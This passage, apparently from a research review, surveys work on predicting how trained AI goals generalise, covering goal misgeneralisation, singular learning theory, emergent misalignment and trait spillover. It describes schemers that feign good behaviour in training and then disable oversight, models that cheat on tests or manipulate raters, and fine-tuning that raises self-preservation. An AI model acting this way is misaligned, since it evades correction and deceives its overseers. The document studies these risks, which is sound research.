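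They also proposed a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares the hypothesis that a run came from an agent pursuing some goal with the hypothesis that it came from an unoptimised device with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to a target's old position after the target had moved. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new place. The method becomes impractical in larger settings because it needs a prior probability for every goal the system might have. A developer who wanted to sum over goals would face the same difficulty.

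Overall scores can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at dodging monsters and lava.

If the two goals call for different behaviour in some training levels, the reward starts to favour the intended one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels helped greatly. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region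 before the agent stopped relying on location.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic remedy. An adversary picks the training levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. A theorem in the paper implies that the adversary should pick levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and it did so in every set-up but one. In a cheese maze, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1 percent of the underlying levels distinguished the cheese from the corner, while agents trained on randomly sampled levels did not.

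With enough variety in training, a model learns the intended goal rather than a competing one. A feasibility estimate could in principle give the amount needed, but so far researchers have found it by trial and error for each game.

### 298 agents and 276 tests

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its training pipeline. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards objects with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each run lasted at most 200 steps. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and had one goal object. Some agents went through one stage and others through two, for instance with a blue diamond as the first goal and a red cross as the second. Some mazes also contained a distractor,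 a different object that earned nothing.

Brown and Young report 190 training pipelines and 298 agents. (Of these agents, 108 trained without distractors, and 108 plus 190 makes 298, so the 190 are probably the pipelines they added later, with one agent each.)

Brown and Young tested the agents with 24 objects in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. Each agent ran 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, for about 8.2 million runs across all agents. Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

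Most of these choices had no counterpart in training, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent and let the difference between two scores fix the probability of choosing one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

This is the Elo system used in chess, in different units, and it is a demanding test of consistency. If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73 percent of the time, a score difference of 1, and a ring over a plus sign 73 percent of the time, it must pick the cross over the plus sign 88 percent of the time to fit the scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of pairs. So 24 scores summarise an agent's choices across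 276 pairs well, and these agents have goals in the sense defined above.

### The projection rule

Predicting those scores from the training history takes a model of how training changes them. Brown and Young replace the 4.8 million parameters of the real network with ten weights, w, matching the number of colours and shapes. A table of saliences, S, sets how strongly each feature attracts learning and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. The value of an object with features φ is

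V = φ · Sw

To simulate a training stage, the model adjusts the weights in whatever direction makes a hypothetical agent more likely to reach the goal object. A further term, with strength τ, makes the weights settle when the goal object's value reaches 1/τ. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted parameters, which are the table's 55 adjustable entries, τ, and a common starting weight.

When a stage has no distractor and runs until the weights settle, its effect reduces to one line:

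w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here V_old is the goal object's value before the stage began. The numerator is the target value minus V_old, and the rule divides this shortfall among the goal's features, giving more to the salient ones. Geometrically, this is a projection, because the weight settings that give the goal object exactly the target value form a flat surface, and training moves the weights to the nearest point on it.

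Suppose the salience is 2 for shape and 1 for each colour, training on one feature has no effect on others, the target value is 5 and the weights start at 0. The first stage trains the agent on a red cross. The vector Sᵀφ has a 2 for cross and a 1 for red, so its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the multiplier is 5 / 5 = 1, and the weights become 2 for cross and 1 for red. A feature's value is its salience times its weight, so the cross shape has a value of 2 × 2 = 4 and red has a value of 1 × 1 = 1. Salience affects both how fast the weight grows and how much each unit of weight adds to the value, so a feature with twice the salience ends up with four times the value.

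The second stage trains the same agent on a black cross. The agent already values the cross at 4, so the shortfall is only 1 and the multiplier is 1/5. The weight for cross rises from 2 to 2.4, which raises its value to 4.8. Black gets a weight and a value of 0.2. Red is not part of the new goal, so its value stays at 1.

| Value after training on | Cross shape | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
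| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

After the second stage a red cross is worth 5.8 and a black cross 5, so the agent should choose the red cross about 69 percent of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. If it had trained on the black cross alone, the colour black would be worth 1. Because the earlier training had already made the shape valuable, the colour gained little value in the second stage. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A dog that already expects food when a bell rings learns little about a light that comes on with the bell.

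The real agents broadly behaved this way. Features from the first stage kept much of their value after the second, a feature that both goals shared grew stronger, and a new feature that appeared alongside a shared one gained little. The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when they didn't. The rule also explains this, since goals with no shared features update separate weights, as long as training on one feature doesn't affect the others.

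The fitted saliences are generally higher for shapes than for colours, with the cross highest and black, the colour of the maze walls, lowest. If the weights start from zero, the shape of a red cross gets about twice as much of the value as its colour, and the shape of a black cross gets nearly seven times as much. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43, which corresponds to an agent that reaches its goal about 81 percent of the time.

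### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young score each version of the model by how far its predicted probabilities are from the observed ones (the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match). The first column below covers all the agents. For the second, they fitted the parameters only to agents trained in one stage, then tested the predictions on agents trained in two.

| Version | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
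|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent afterwards | 0.092 | – |

The full model covers nearly four fifths of the distance in loss between guessing and the scores fitted afterwards, which are the best that any model of this type could do. It picks the object that the agent preferred in 87.7 percent of pairs, or 79.0 percent if Brown and Young leave out the runs that reached neither object. The 79.0 percent is probably fairer to compare with the 89.7 percent for fitted scores, which also concerns choices between two objects. Both accuracy figures come from the data used for fitting, but holding out a quarter of the pipelines raised the loss only from 0.151 to 0.153.

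The last column of figures comes closest here to a calculation made before building the system. Brown and Young used short pipelines to find the saliences that govern longer ones, as Fermi did with his small piles. Their method has the same weakness as a scaling law, though, because the saliences come from fitting agents' behaviour, not from separate measurements of the network. A developer with a new kind of network would have to train many small agents before predicting anything about a larger one.

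Brown and Young study how early goals shape later ones, but a version of their model that ignores the order of training does almost as well as the full model. Across all agents, the difference is 0.002, less than the cross-validation standard error of about 0.003. It grows to 0.017 on the two-stage agents, where order ought to matter most. They conclude that order effects are real but explain a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

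Brown and Young acknowledge other limits. They used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of task and at most two stages, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The saliences may not carry over even to a similar maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem or a red line. The agents took the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape, whereas agents in Brown and Young's mazes generally favoured shape. The two experiments used different networks and drew the objects differently, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Nobody has shown that salience is a constant, as a cross-section is in physics.

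Each pipeline also had only one random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial parameters and the order of its training levels. To see how much the seed matters, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. They gave 100 agents that differed only in seed a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, and many preferred the line while others preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents that had happened to learn to detect the line through the red channel went for the gem, while those that had learned to detect it through the green channel went for the line.

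Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable.

Brown and Young ran one seed per pipeline, so they cannot tell whether a wrong prediction comes from a fault in the model or an unusual run, though they argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for this. A usable P(g | T, M) would have to include the spread across seeds, because a developer who trains one large model sees only one result from that spread. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that repeating their experiment on the most advanced models would be infeasible.

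### The behavioural selection model

Brown and Young knew which features might matter because they had designed the objects. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whose possible goals are as varied as its training text, so researchers have proposed more general accounts. One is Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, which one of the two restated in the Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

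The post uses the term "cognitive patterns" for processes inside the network that drive the system's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a highly rewarded action, so a pattern can cause its own survival by producing actions that get rewarded. According to the post, the patterns most likely to drive behaviour after deployment are therefore those whose actions did most to get them selected during training.

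Training could produce several kinds of AI that earn high reward. A fitness-seeker seeks reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake. A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because it needs to reach deployment with its influence intact. A kludge is a bundle of narrow tendencies that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. All three would cheat on a badly designed coding test if cheating earned the most reward.

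They would behave differently after deployment. A kludge would probably keep using familiar tricks and would be unlikely to pursue new strategies competently. A more capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to secure a high score, including manipulating the people who award it. A schemer might disable oversight or try to influence the training of later models. A developer who sees a model cheat on tests therefore needs to know why it cheats to predict what it will do elsewhere.

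The weakest premise is that selection explains most of a system's motivation. The post concedes that the model omits reflection, in which a system reasons about its own aims, and that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of its motivation. It also concedes that the model omits culture. Selection in the ancestral environment leaves much of human motivation unexplained, and culture may similarly change AI systems after deployment if they share memories and communicate over long periods. The post adds that current systems tend to become incoherent over very long stretches of text.

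Another objection is that these patterns behave alike in training only if training finds the single most rewarded behaviour, an assumption the post states in a footnote. Real training usually stops short of finding that behaviour, and a kludge would miss an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat that a fitness-seeker would take. This may help a developer, because tests that create such opportunities could provide evidence about which of the two the developer has.

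To the extent that the patterns behave alike, selection on behaviour cannot rank them, just as the reward in CoinRun could not rank the coin above the right-hand wall. The post calls the model "quite predictive and useful to understand", but it only narrows the list of goals in the sum and gives no probabilities to weight the three. Something else must determine which pattern training produces. One candidate is what pretraining has already put into the network, which is the idea behind *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Another is simplicity.

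### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives simplicity a precise meaning for systems such as neural networks. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it in *You Are What You Eat* to argue that training data shape a model's internal structure, which in turn determines how the model behaves in new situations.

They trace the problem that CoinRun illustrates to differences in how networks compute the same answers, and they claim that patterns in the data decide which computations form. The part of this claim backed by a theorem concerns the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. It is defined using the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within some small margin of the solution's. Halving that margin shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of 2^λ. A solution in a broad, flat basin has a low λ because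 many small changes to its parameters leave its loss almost unchanged, while a solution that needs its parameters set precisely has a high λ.

Suppose a simple but misaligned solution u competes with a complex but aligned solution v. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of the misaligned one are

log [p(u) / p(v)] ≈ (ℓ_v − ℓ_u) × n + (λ_v − λ_u) × log n

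where ℓ is the average loss per example. The aligned solution fits the data better, so the first term is negative and grows with n. It is also more complex, so the second term is positive but grows much more slowly. The misaligned solution remains the more probable as long as

n / log n < (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)

In an invented example where the aligned solution has a λ higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.01, the misaligned solution stays favoured for about the first 117,000 examples. If the aligned solution's loss is lower by only 0.001, perhaps because the two solutions disagree only in rare cases, the number rises to about 1.4 million. If the two never differ on the training data, their losses are equal and the simpler solution stays favoured however much data the developer adds. So data that specify the aligned behaviour perfectly can still produce a misaligned model if there are too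 few examples.

Of the proposals here, this inequality looks most like a critical-mass formula because it gives a threshold based on measurable quantities. Measuring them is difficult, though, because λ is specific to each solution. A developer would need examples of both the aligned and the misaligned solution before calculating which one training will favour.

The theorem also concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters, whereas training follows one path downhill from one starting point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small networks first approached a simple solution and then settled on a complex one that memorised. The theory suggests this order, though in this case the simple solution was the one that generalised to new cases.

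The claim that aligned behaviour is the more complex option is a further assumption. The argument for it is that human values involve many edge cases and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that satisfies the specification on most inputs needs fewer effective parameters. But pretraining on human writing may already have built much of what a model needs to represent those distinctions, in which case the extra complexity could be small.

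Current alignment methods, from fine-tuning to training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce that data, so the model's structure also shapes it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They proved that λ, calculated from regret instead of loss, governs which policies are most probable as experience accumulates. This implies that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a grid world it did so in sudden steps, with regret falling sharply as λ rose. The theory predicted the order of these changes but not when each would happen.

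Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to align models by shaping their data needs to understand the whole chain from data to behaviour. One objection is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They answer that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed pressures and temperatures to extremes. Another objection is that the chain may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards after deployment. They grant that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach, but argue that difficulty does not make it unnecessary.

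### Steering which rule a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, applied the theory to a task with two known solutions. They trained small networks to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested, as (()()) is and ))(( is not. They excluded from training every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so checking the nesting and just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets both fit the data perfectly. On the excluded strings, a network that checks the nesting scores close to 1, and one that only counts scores close to 0.

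Instead of adding strings that distinguish the rules, Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would change the complexity of one rule more than that of the other. They calculated each example's susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push, which here means how much λ changes when the example gets slightly more weight. For a small change dh in the data, the change in the measured quantities μ is

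dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. Inverting the table gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in μ. For the brackets, the answer is roughly to give each example a weight proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities under the two rules.

From measurements on 30 trained networks, Wang and Murfet identified a kind of string that makes the nesting rule more complex: "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. They predicted that adding such strings to the training data would push networks towards counting. All 100 networks they trained on the new data learned to count, with an average score of 0.004 on the omitted strings, compared with 0.310 for 100 networks trained on the original data. Both rules give the added strings the same label, so Wang and Murfet changed what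 the networks learned without showing them any cases where the rules disagree.

The opposite change worked less well. They added "almost equal" strings, which they expected to make the counting rule more complex. The average score rose from 0.310 to 0.497, so more networks learned to nest, as predicted. But the measured λ fell for both rules, and much more for nesting, so the change had made nesting simpler instead of making counting more complex. They suggest that the theory covers only very small changes in the data, and theirs were not small. The calculation gave the direction of both shifts but not their size, so a developer could not have used it to predict that all 100 networks would learn to count.

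They also tried the method on a tiny language model with two layers and 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a mechanism that lets a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the same text. They gave the tokens that most involve this circuit 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting. With zero weight the circuit almost entirely failed to form, and with extra weight it formed sooner. Models at four times the normal weight often had three of the circuit's copying components, while those at normal weight typically had one and sometimes two.

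## Predicting how a trained trait spreads to other behaviour

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training examples do not cover. For example, a language model fine-tuned only on computer code may afterwards write differently about politics, medicine or its own future.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks. It also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and offering harmful or illegal advice. On a set of selected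 questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw.

Betley and colleagues compared these models with three kinds of control: models trained on secure code, models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and models trained on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of the controls became misaligned in the same broad way. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the work by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports ten training runs on the insecure code and six for each control, so one unlucky run does not explain the result.

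The flaws alone cannot explain the effect, because the control models learned from identical code in conversations where the user had asked for it to be insecure. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent behind the replies matters, since hiding a security hole in a stranger's program shows an intent to harm that writing one on request does not.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Misaligned answers are nearly absent in weaker recent models, but their rate is about 20 percent in GPT-4o and about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. Training data other than code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with sequences of numbers such as 666 and 911, which a model had generated under instructions to be evil, and other researchers produced it with bad medical advice. The rate also depends on how the test question is worded. It rose when Betley and colleagues asked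 the insecure-code models to format their answers as Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

A developer who read all 6,000 coding examples before training would have found bad code but nothing about enslaving people. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs "a mature science of alignment" that can predict such effects.

### The persona selection model

The main explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. A user is therefore talking to something like a character in a story. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code makes a different character more likely, one who would sabotage code and who also has opinions on other subjects.

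The idea has a natural form in probability. If a reply is r times as probable coming from a malicious character as from a helpful one, then after n such replies

odds of malicious character = starting odds × rⁿ

Suppose the malicious character starts out a million times less probable and r is 1.1. The odds are then even after about 145 examples, and after 290 they are a million to one in its favour. If the users asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so r is 1 and the odds stay the same however many examples there are, which matches the controls.

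The arithmetic is only a sketch, because fine-tuning doesn't multiply probabilities this neatly and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time rather than always. A forecast would also need the starting odds and the ratio r for each character the model can play. Without those numbers, a developer can use Marks and colleagues' account to make sense of a result but not to calculate one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and hope for theories that can predict the alignment properties of future systems.

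### Forecasting failures from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction with AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions of the form "If we fine-tune this model on this dataset, will this failure get worse?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and resisting shutdown.

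Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle failure in one field, such as finance answers that hide their uncertainty. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a second model, acting as a safety reviewer, did not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain verified factual questions and answers, which should be harmless. The other sixteen come from two real collections of training conversations, and most have bad examples mixed in at 10, 25 or 50 percent.

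To get the true answers, Chen and colleagues ran the fine-tuning and then gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, 20 times each. Exactly one option in each question is misaligned. They count a failure as having emerged if the model picks that option significantly more often than before, and if the increase exceeds what harmless data produce in the same model. (Whether multiple-choice answers reveal a model's real dispositions is a separate problem.)

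They fitted their own forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, using datasets that were also left out of the fitting. This resembles a developer's position before training a new model. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22 percent).

One of the two scores for the forecasts is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing every forecast by ten leaves it unchanged.

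The Brier score checks the numbers themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who knows only that 22 percent of failures emerge, and so always forecasts 22 percent, averages 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. A useful forecaster has to average less than that.

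Chen and colleagues simply asked 17 leading language models for a probability, and most did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. When the model due for training forecast its own changes, it scored 0.448, worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the question into four signals, all available before training:

- the base rate, meaning how often this failure emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs;
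- how coherently the dataset pushes towards this particular failure, as scored by a language model from another model's report on the data;
- the highest such score the dataset gets for any of the failures, which stands for how broadly it corrupts;
- how often the model already picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability, combines the four signals. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted weights are 0.96, −0.50, 2.40 and −0.19, and the constant is −1.97. A case that is average on every signal gets a forecast of 1/(1 + e^1.97), or 12 percent. If the dataset scores one standard deviation worse than average on both signals that come from reading it, the forecast rises to 48 percent. If the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast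 rises to 71 percent.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 22 percent | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Base rate of each failure only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and the model's answers before training | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals in its prompt | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

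The best forecaster's Brier score of 0.134 is about 23 percent lower than the 0.17 of a constant forecast. The improvement is modest, and about half of it comes from knowing which failures are common, without looking at the data. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked the cases nearly as well using the same four signals, but its probabilities were so far off that a constant forecast of 22 percent would have scored better.

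The base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer decide which of two datasets is more likely to make a model deceptive. The overall AUROC does not show this weakness, but within one kind of failure the base rate's AUROC is exactly 0.500. The full forecaster gets 0.792 because it also reads the data, which makes it useful for choosing between datasets.

The forecaster does little to distinguish between models, because only its last signal depends on the model and that signal has a small weight. Chen and colleagues say their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. In their training runs, up to 40 percent of the variation in outcomes came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, though this upper limit includes noise. In terms of the factor P(g | T, M), the forecaster has some information about the training data T and very little about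 the model M.

### Which values move together

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how much training a model to follow one value changes how it treats many others. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Public datasets had enough examples of 49, so they trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of those values separately. They used both supervised fine-tuning on good replies and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable.

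They then tested each model on 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how far the base model sides with a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the same figure after training, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

If training a model to be patient raises its support for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training closed half the gap to 1. If support falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5, because the training removed half the original support.

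To predict G before training, Liu and colleagues measured how similar two values look and checked whether more similar values had larger effects on each other. They scored the result by rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, which compares two orderings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a forecaster ranks five effects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the true order is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A more intuitive reading is the chance of putting two randomly chosen items in the right order. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, this chance is about 65 percent for a correlation of 0.45, 76 percent for 0.71 and 50 percent for zero.

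The similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless for predicting the measured effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, reached 0.45. One of these methods uses what Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers run the model on replies that express a value and replies that oppose it, then take the average difference in activations. Two values count as similar if their differences point in a similar direction.

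No predictor based on similarity could reach 1, because it predicts the same effect in both directions between two traits, and the actual effects of training differ. For example, teaching patience may affect honesty more than teaching honesty affects patience. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for symmetric predictors at about 0.89, and predictions from activations reach about half of that.

The failure of the written descriptions matters in practice because developers describe the behaviour they want in words. How similar two values sound may not match how closely they are linked in the network, so developers cannot tell from reading such a document which values will rise and fall together.

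Liu and colleagues also tested whether activations could predict how well a model holds to its trained values. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that contradicted those values into its conversations and checked whether it returned to them. Models held to their values better when those values had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' descriptions was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer could compute activation similarity for many candidate sets without training on any of them, although it would predict the outcome only roughly.

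### Spillover across 24 traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting spillover, the change in one measured trait caused by training a model on a different trait. The study used 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. It tested three models, Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

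They raised one trait at a time in up to four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample replies, or reinforcement learning with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. The judge then scored the model on all 24 traits. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the intended one.

Some of the changes were unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to be cooperative increased its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on a scale based on the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 on the same scale. Both effects appeared in all three models.

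The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of prediction and the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The last column converts this correlation into the chance of ordering two effects correctly, again assuming normality.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning run on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
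| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| The same effect in reverse (training B, measuring A) | 0.18 | 56% |

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could read the definitions of all the traits, the test questions and the judge's instructions, but it did worse than a prediction that ignores which trait the developers trained and assumes the average change, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B the drift pointed back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits, as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid the training that had turned the base model into an assistant. So a developer can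 predict a good part of the side effects without knowing the purpose of the training. Some of the 0.71 may come from drift that the models share.

The best prediction came from running the same experiment on a different model, without using any theory. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict. They ran each combination once, with 50 examples per trait, so some of the prediction errors are due to chance differences between runs. Some of the traits also overlap by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation.

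### Why the training method matters to the persona account

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait affect other traits rather differently, with a correlation of only 0.42 between their effects. The effects of a single method correlate more strongly across different models, at 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning. Measurement noise cannot explain the gap, because it would lower all three correlations.

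A strong version of the persona selection model predicts that training a model to be narcissistic would affect its other traits in similar ways whether developers used examples or rewards. On this view, training selects a narcissistic character, and the model's other traits come with that character.

A defender of the persona account could answer that the two methods give the model different evidence about which character to adopt. The sample replies for fine-tuning came mostly from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and probably carried some of its manner as well as the trait. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own replies, so it could end up with a different narcissistic character. Hunter and colleagues admit that their examples never isolate a single trait. But if the selected character depends on incidental features of the training data and method, a developer needs to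 know which features matter and by how much, and the persona account doesn't provide that.

A weaker version fits the evidence better. Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that moved together in all three models, one around narcissism and risk-taking, one around agreeableness and care for the user, and one around honesty and cooperation. These groups partly resemble human personality, and correlations from human psychology weakly predicted spillover, at 0.32. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

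### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment weakens with distance from the training data, and that this distance can be measured in the base model. They averaged the base model's activations on the training examples to find the centre of the data, then measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from it. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the model's replies to these prompts for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got more evil replies. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

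This is about as strong as Hunter and colleagues' best prediction, and it doesn't require training a second model. But there are three reasons to give the correlation less weight. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, although it appeared in many layers. And for three of their four datasets, the prompts nearest the data were also the most open-ended, so they left the most room for an evil answer. The fourth dataset, insecure code, showed no such pattern.

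They also asked a different question from Chen and colleagues, starting with datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment and predicting where it would show up. A developer with a new dataset first needs to know whether it will cause emergent misalignment at all. Distance could still help to choose test questions, because a problem is easiest to find with the questions most like the training data. Betley and colleagues' results with Python answers also suggest this.

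The method failed when prompts changed slightly. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness scores of the answers had an average spread of more than 50 points in each of the four models they report. In a comparison of three models, the correlation with distance fell to between −0.06 and −0.12. They recovered correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 by fitting a direction in the network's activations that tracks evilness. Fitting this direction requires scores from the model after the bad fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to test a trained model but not to decide whether to train one.

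Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against the persona account. They argue that if fine-tuning had switched the model to an evil character, it should behave like a model told to be evil. Across four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with an evil system prompt. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely among the four models. It was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. These results count against a complete switch of character, but hardly against a version of the persona account in which the context helps decide which character appears.

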